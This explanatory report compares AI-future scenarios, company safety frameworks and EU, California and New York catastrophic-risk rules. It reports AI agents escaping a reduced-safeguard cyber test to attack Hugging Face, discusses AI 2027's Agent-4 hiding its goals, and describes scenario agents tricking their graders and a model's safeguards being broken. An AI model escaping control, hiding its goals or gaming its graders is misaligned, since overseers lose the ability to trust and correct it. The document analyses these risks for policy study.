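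AI 2027 does not include a scenario in which progress stalls. It says the changes it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, but a story with dates can show only one speed. War between the United States and China is a constant threat but never breaks out. OpenBrain's safeguards prevent terrorists from using the public version of Agent-3 to make a biological weapon.

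*AI 2027* also leaves out the future its authors want. They wrote in 2025 that neither ending was a recommendation and that their advice would be quite different. They published that advice in July 2026 in an essay, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. AI companies would disclose everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This thirteen-year delay is a third branch, and it differs from the slowdown ending much more than the race ending does.

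### A best guess and an answer to a different question

AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy.

That goal fits only one of the endings. The race ending came first and is a forecast of what seemed most plausible. The other ending came from returning to the fork and asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control, so it is closer to an account of what success would require. Readers see the two as options to choose between, which invites the even split of probability that experiments on partition dependence have found.

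The title caused more confusion. When the story appeared, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but their medians were later. The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees a 75% chance that such AI arrives later, and the median falls in 2029. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that things move at least that quickly.

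Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later over 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a reader's scorecard of the story's predictions, reports that Kokotajlo brought his median forward to mid-2028 that spring. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

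The August update also clarified that the forecasts from then on describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. This is sensible to forecast, but it makes the dates harder to check. If superintelligence is late and governments have seriously regulated AI in the meantime, nobody will be able to say for certain that the forecasters were wrong.

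### The story against events

AI 2027 is at least specific enough to check against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025, and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The August update raised the figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were included.

| In the story | What happened |
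|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| OpenBrain leads its American rivals by 3–9 months | The leading companies were 0–2 months apart |
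| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's best models trail by about six months in mid-2026 | Roughly right |

At 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the events it places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come about 32 months after publication (21 divided by 0.65), in December 2027. Those it places in December 2027 would come in about May 2029. The forecasters moved this window later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power to slow.

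These scores depend heavily on the baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their website, which they themselves disclosed they had drawn wrongly. The reader's scorecard from April 2026 lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and the rest as still emerging or too early to test.

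AI 2027 has been most interestingly wrong about public alarm. In August 2026 the authors called this their biggest predictive error, because the survey they had chosen as a measure showed no rise in concern. Within weeks, dozens of members of Congress were demanding action in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, about thirteen months before the leaked memo has the same effect in the story. A plainer warning had already come in July 2026, when around a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the story, Agent-4 does nothing so visible before the fork, so the committee has only ambiguous clues to go on.

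The technology has developed somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027, and the warnings have come earlier. A real committee in the same position would have more evidence than the fictional one, and probably more time.

AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and describes everything after that as much less certain. Correctly forecasting a company's revenue is an achievement, but it is very little evidence on the more disputed question of whether a highly capable AI would hide its goals from the people who made it.

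### Readers in government

The best-known official to have read AI 2027 is JD Vance, the American vice president, who mentioned reading it to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The committee in the story's race ending reasons the same way. But this worry was common in Washington before the story appeared, so his answer doesn't show that the story changed his mind. If it did affect him, it did not make him favour a slowdown.

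On 30 September 2026, AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that AI companies might automate all of their research "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He used the Hugging Face attack to explain the danger, and said that automated companies would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger. The invitation shows that senators wanted to hear his forecast, but the attack and three weeks of headlines about extinction had also given them reason to, so it is hard to say how much the AI 2027 story itself contributed.

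### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. *Prospect* called the paper important, "if much less hyped". Unlike *AI 2027*, it has no plot. It argues for seeing AI as a technology like electricity rather than as a potential superintelligence. A "normal" technology in this sense can change almost everything, as electricity did, but the change takes decades and people stay in charge of it.

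Their main argument distinguishes between what AI can do in a laboratory, the products that companies build with it, and the habits of the people who use those products. Laboratory capabilities can advance very quickly, but habits change more slowly because they depend on training, law, safety testing and the reorganisation of work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to redesign their plants around electric motors. On this view, an Agent-3 could exist in March 2027 and most hospitals would still be running much as before.

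The AI Futures Project could accept most of that and still defend its story. Until the end of 2027, the race ending doesn't require hospitals to adopt AI, only that one company let AI run its research and a few dozen powerful people take an AI's advice. The real disagreement is over whether AI can become overwhelmingly capable inside one company, without long contact with the outside world, and whether the people there would hand over control. Coding has already gone a long way in that direction. AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Kokotajlo told the senators. This counts against any claim that adoption is slow everywhere, though software companies are the easiest case for adoption.

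The policy advice differs accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted hands because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the government concentrates power in this way by giving OpenBrain its rivals' computing power.

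In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the two of them and Rishi Bommasani argue that people mostly respond to AI either by expecting superintelligence to remake society or by defending things as they are. They think a different position is neglected, one that treats AI as transformative and calls for institutions to change without assuming that superintelligence is coming. They take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that it must lead to superintelligence, partly because AI performs far worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

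If the only two categories are superintelligence and business as usual, someone who thinks ordinary AI will upend courts, schools and labour markets is grouped with the complacent. That view is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which requires capable AI and weak institutions but not superintelligence. The view is less helpful to an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the race ending in AI 2027 is roughly right, since better courts and schools would do little about Agent-5.

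### Ten endings, and two hopeful paths

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a set of scenarios in *The future of AI*, an approach that *AI 2027* had avoided. *The future of AI* uses two main critical uncertainties: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control AI development. Further factors bring the set to five scenarios with two endings each.

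"Plateau" describes a future that *AI 2027* leaves out. Developers run short of good training data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In early 2027 a leading company bets everything on one huge training run. If the run fails, AI shares collapse and start-ups close, but people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and fairly dull. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough and one of them releases its model openly. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the model's safeguards. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for automated attacks that overwhelm small companies and local governments.

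The fork in "Plateau" depends on whether a technique works, rather than on a committee's vote as in *AI 2027*, so it helps readers prepare for either result instead of showing them whom to persuade. The scenario labels are less reliable guides. The second ending of "Plateau" begins with a leap in what AI can do, and an official who skipped the scenario because its title suggests that little happens would miss the most detailed account of open models going wrong.

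CFG advises testing policies against all the futures and strengthening whatever helps in most of them, especially cybersecurity, economic structures and public institutions. It also warns that power over AI could become concentrated outside Europe. Another scenario, "Big AI", has an ending in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. CFG's scenarios are not a fully independent check on *AI 2027*, since CFG gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including that one.

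The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, which describes two futures that differ in what people choose to build. In one, developers concentrate on tool AI, which helps people with particular tasks and doesn't pursue goals of its own. In the other, many groups develop and share defensive technology, such as better protection against cyberattacks and epidemics, so that no single actor has to be trusted with everyone's safety. These categories lead to the advice to fund tools and defences and be wary of autonomous general agents. Both futures are hopeful by design. They give funders something to aim for, which *AI 2027* deliberately did not, but they are a poor guide to what happens if companies keep building agents, as they have.

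### One story or several

Writing a single story in detail requires answering questions that a summary can skip. To describe the theft of Agent-2, AI 2027 had to explain how spies could move such a large file without being stopped. In its account, about 25 servers each leak around 4% of the model, and the operation takes less than two hours. A security engineer can check those details, unlike a security score of 2 out of 5. The same method works on policy proposals. Lawfare calls it "scenario scrutiny", which means testing an idea by writing out how it would work in practice.

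Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, though. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Yet spelling out an outcome usually makes it seem more likely to readers, as research on support theory found. A single story also gives them one date and one culprit as starting points for their own estimates.

In response to this criticism, the authors say they explored many other branches and are not attached to this one, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which are worth running even though no war would follow the script. They also argue that vague claims about the future are worse because nobody can show them to be wrong.

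The last point is right, but it supports using dates and numbers, which a set of several stories can also include. In "Plateau", progress levels off further by late 2026. That didn't happen, so anyone can see that the scenario was wrong. The main drawback of a set of stories is that it holds readers' attention less well, since ten endings are harder to remember than two. A set also doesn't remove anchoring, because the number of scenarios can sway readers' estimates too.

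A single story does less harm if readers know how likely its authors think it is. Alexander gave such an estimate on his blog when AI 2027 came out. A note explaining that 2027 was the most likely year, not the median, appeared on the story's own page in November 2025, seven months after publication.

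## The risks that AI companies choose to test for

AI companies can ignore a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the largest ones have promised to act on certain risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names these risks, explains how staff will test new models for them and commits the company to some response. A risk named in the framework can sometimes delay a release, while the handling of any other risk depends on the company's other policies or on people outside it.

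### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk used two categories. Misuse meant people using AI to do harm, such as a fraudster with a faked video. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. People worried about misuse look for a bad actor to stop, and people worried about accidents look for an engineer who should have been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structural risk, which is harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one malicious user or faulty system.

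Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one common account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it made nuclear-armed submarines easier to find. A government with purely defensive aims might then feel it had to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

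One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether changing one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger. After Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, commentators first blamed the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A company that treated the crash purely as an accident might have paid for better cameras and left that pressure in place.

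The Uber crash was still an accident in the ordinary sense, so the categories overlap, and the choice between them depends on how far back someone traces the causes. The choice also affects who gets the blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a harm "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is a drawback when companies classify harms themselves, because a company that calls a harm structural may be excusing itself even if it is right about the causes.

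### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's early plans, set out in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), instead sort possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and describe what the company would do in each case.

| Scenario | Assumption | Anthropic's intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training models on human feedback, are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps help policymakers with structural risks |
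| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and warn the world so that institutions can stop dangerous development |

This scheme is more useful to a research manager than a scale from good to bad, because each scenario leads to different work. Anthropic planned a mix of research that would be useful across much of the range, including methods for reading a model's internal workings in case simpler training methods failed. It gave no probabilities for the three scenarios.

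Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as if it could be in the pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. That is prudent, but years of reassuring test results would not settle which scenario is true.

Addressing structural risks appears as a possible main task only in the optimistic scenario, where alignment turns out to be easy. But these risks arguably matter more in the intermediate scenario, where safety depends on having enough time for careful research and competition reduces that time. Anthropic did warn that rapid progress could set off races between companies or countries. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, that it did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's own founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face pressure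 to go faster. Uber's engineers faced similar pressure.

### What the current frameworks cover

The safety frameworks sort risks mainly by what a model can do. They set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

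The table compares that framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | None | Threshold |
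| Cyberattacks | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | None | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Under research | Threshold | Threshold, grouped with AI research |
| Structural risk | None | None | None |

"None" means that no test result in that category triggers a response under the framework. The company may still address the risk in other ways. Anthropic, for instance, handles many such risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

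OpenAI explains its selection most fully. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual disempowerment would not easily meet these criteria, because people could lose their influence while staying healthy and getting richer.

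### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

When a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal safety group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

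Google DeepMind sets an earlier alert level so that staff can prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches a critical level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the company must also do this before high-risk internal use. Further development can continue in the meantime, but the company must also judge that the model is secure enough.

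Anthropic's obligations changed most in 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The policy was rewritten on 24 February and now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, committing it only to the plans. For AI that could automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even the best-equipped states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it can choose whether to pause.

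The original promises were meant partly to get developers to work urgently on safeguards by making new capabilities depend on them, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by Holden Karnofsky. The new version keeps some of that pressure through public goals and regular risk reports, but missing a goal no longer requires a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises the company would not follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

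Because of these differences, having a threshold for a risk is a weak sign of how seriously a company treats it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies, eight of which included conditions for halting development.

OpenAI applied the strictest kind of threshold to its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also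 rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

A company that spends this much on a risk is clearly acting on its list of risks. But the threshold may not be the only reason for the spending, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks before, and that attack would have called for a response under any framework. OpenAI also rewrote the rules just as a model reached their highest level, which looks convenient, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update them before that point.

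The Hugging Face attack also shows that putting a risk in a category gives little protection by itself. In 2025 OpenAI had warned that a model with strong hacking skills that could act alone for long periods might escape the controls containing it. It put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards on its research list, for risks it could not yet measure rigorously. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were in an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards when they escaped. OpenAI had therefore foreseen most of what went wrong, and the harm happened during a test for one of the dangers on its list.

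### Persuasion comes off one list and goes onto another

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. The version of 15 April 2025 removed it, moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list, and split "model autonomy" into several categories, of which only AI self-improvement is still tracked.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It continued to ban political manipulation with its products and to investigate influence campaigns, but persuasion tests were no longer tied to release decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Some experts praised the new version for its clearer categories, while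 the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where one could reasonably expect severe harm to result.

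The two companies classified much the same ability differently. OpenAI treated it as a problem for society as a whole, which put it outside the company's framework, while Google DeepMind included it in its own framework as a powerful tool that a person could misuse. The advantage of Google DeepMind's choice is that somebody must now measure the ability before a release. But its threshold concerns misuse, so it is poorly suited to a popular chatbot that gradually shifts the views of millions of people without anyone intending it.

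Manipulation returned to one of OpenAI's documents on 28 May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document was meant to show how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU, and that the older framework remained the foundation. These requirements therefore most likely explain the new entries, and OpenAI may not have changed its view of how severe the risk from persuasion is.

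Most other changes in 2026 were to thresholds rather than the list of risks. On 17 April Google DeepMind added a lower set of levels to catch less extreme dangers sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers this an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May and its threshold for automated research on 8 July. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

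### Risks that companies name but do not test for

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but proposes safeguards only for the first two. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. They explicitly set structural risks aside because the category is so large that each risk tends to need its own approach, and because the remedies often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create.

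That is a fair limit for a technical paper. Google DeepMind's framework has a broader purpose, which is to address severe risks from the company's most capable models, but it barely covers structural risk either. It mentions structural risk only as one way in which AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has published a much wider list than the company's policy contains. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, and asks what could go wrong if it appeared. He groups the dangers under five headings:

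- AI systems acting on hostile goals of their own
- individuals or groups using AI for destruction
- dictators, companies or other powerful actors using AI to seize power
- mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth
- indirect effects of very rapid change, including the loss of a sense of purpose

He adds that there may be risks he has not considered. Anthropic rewrote its policy a month after the essay. The policy's thresholds for misaligned systems and for biological and chemical weapons correspond to the essay's first two headings, although the essay's idea of destruction is wider than those weapons. The policy partly covers the seizure of power by recommending that, if AI can automate research, controls be strong enough to stop even a developer's own chief executive from misusing the AI. The policy has no threshold for unemployment, concentrated wealth or the loss of purpose.

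Adding a risk to an essay does not oblige anyone to run a test or delay a product, so the gap between the two lists is not evidence of hypocrisy. It does show that the policy's categories are not simply a list of what Anthropic's chief executive fears.

### Can a framework cover only what one company can test and prevent?

Companies defend narrow lists mainly by arguing that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and that a vague category would make it easy for a company to declare its own models safe. These are good reasons to want tests, but weaker reasons to leave a risk out, since companies keep hard-to-measure risks on their lists when they think them important enough.

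One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In its July revision, Anthropic clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it has kept revising the threshold instead of dropping the risk. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written that concluding its latest model did not meet an earlier version required more subjective judgments than it would like.

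The same threshold also covers research on energy, robotics and weapons, where sudden progress could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic tests only for AI research, though, partly because it is easier to assess. AI research is a sensible place to start, since automating it could speed up everything else. Still, a government worried about a sudden advance in weapons research would learn little from the results.

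The other part of the defence is that one company cannot fix a problem that many create. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its safeguards would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted something comparable. These are strong arguments against promising to solve such problems alone, but not against monitoring them. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already include measures that it cannot guarantee by itself. A developer could likewise report how often its customers or staff act on an AI system's decision without checking it, which few outsiders have the records to do.

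All three frameworks already address competition, but more as a reason for flexibility than as a danger to track. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can argue that its own release adds little risk because other companies' safeguards are weak. Anthropic imposes more conditions on itself. If it relies heavily on such an argument, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get its board's explicit approval.

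Each rule is reasonable for a single company. But if several companies follow rules like these, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, even if no one misuses AI and no system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of harm in 2019, and the companies' own tests would not detect it.

The companies increasingly say that governments should do this. In October 2026 OpenAI called for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. The following month Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Governments are better placed than any company to change the incentives of a whole industry. But legal duties are already based on categories similar to the companies' own, so the law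 may well omit the same risks that a company's framework omits.

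## Catastrophic risk as laws and codes define it

The EU, California and New York have each adopted rules that require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess certain severe risks and report on them. Developers can change their own safety frameworks but not these rules, whose definitions determine which harms they must describe to a regulator.

### The EU's four specified risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health,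 safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Companies could read that definition in many ways, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the part of a code of practice that deals with these risks. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has a recognised way of complying with the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks:

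- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each of these, a company must set measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

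Signatories must also look for other risks. A company first lists the risks its model could pose, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to economic security or democratic processes, and concentration of power. It then studies the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must meet the Act's conditions on capabilities and market impact, and that impact must be able to spread widely through products built on the model. A risk is also more likely to qualify if it develops quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage.

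This is a better catch-all category than the "all other problems" branch in the car experiments, because its examples bring particular harms to mind. But the company sorts the risks itself, and it can put a risk on its first list and then conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

### How the list changed between drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final version. The first, in November 2024, listed six main types of risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five, because automated AI research had become part of "loss of human oversight". The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four.

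| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Compulsory if illegal | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not on main list | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
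| Concentration of power | Not on main list | Not named | Not named | Must consider |
| Human agency | Not on main list | Must consider | Not named | Not named |

The change to discrimination caused a public argument. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, objected that the third draft let companies ignore a harm that AI already causes. The loss of human agency attracted less notice, though it was the closest item on any of these lists to gradual disempowerment. Neither their paper nor a joint letter of protest from campaigners and researchers mentions it. The final code added concentration of power, but this is only a partial substitute, since people could lose influence to AI systems without any company or ruler gaining it.

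The drafters gave several reasons for the shorter list. They wrote that the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", a passage that CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes and disputes. They also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities, whereas older, weaker models can discriminate too. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the joint letter from digital rights groups and researchers, the drafters also wanted to make compliance easy for companies that already had safety frameworks.

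The drafters had the stronger case on the wording of the Act. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model's reach matters only as one reason why the impact is significant. However, the Act's introductory text gives bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of such risks, and the politicians who negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that wide adoption alone could create a systemic risk.

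The critics had better evidence on discrimination. CDT cites research finding that larger models were better at processing African American English but also showed more prejudice against people who use it. If that holds generally, some discrimination does come from advanced capabilities, and the Act would cover it even under the drafters' reading.

The wish to match existing frameworks is the clearest link between the companies' lists and the law. In choosing risks for the second draft, the drafters similarly considered whether companies, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess some aspect of the risk. This is a sensible condition for a workable duty, but it favours risks that someone has already chosen to test for. It can't fully explain the drafters' choices, because they removed discrimination even though researchers had been measuring bias in AI models for years.

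Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe heavy lobbying by industry and pressure from the American government while the experts were writing. That may have shortened the list, but the drafters' reading of the law could have produced the same list without any lobbying. Some critics wanted more risks on the list, but Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act*, its commentary on the third draft, objects that the compulsory risks would shut smaller developers out.

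The final code partly reversed this. A company must now draw on rights risks as examples when it makes its list, where before it might only consider them. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told the IAPP in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the final text contained important provisions on fundamental rights and that companies had won important concessions. Torchio and Goodger welcome the fact that the code no longer ranks systemic risks, but the four specified risks still have a higher status than the rest, because a company must measure them and cannot decide that they don't apply.

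### Fifty people, a billion dollars, one incident

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) records. The law has no open-ended search for risks. Its text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

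- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a serious crime such as murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activities of the federal government, as well as harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

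An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people but covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later lowered the number of victims required and narrowed the kind of event covered. Suppose an AI agent that has escaped its developer steals $2,000 from each of a million people over a year. The earlier wording would have covered the $2 billion in thefts as one scheme. Under the final wording, the developer could argue that there were a million small incidents.

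The definition matters because most of SB 53's duties refer to it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send their assessments of it to the state and protect employees who report it. They must also report serious incidents. The law does not ban dangerous models. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law's approach as starting with transparency to gather evidence for later regulation.

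New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced New York's original definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Large developers must send that office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

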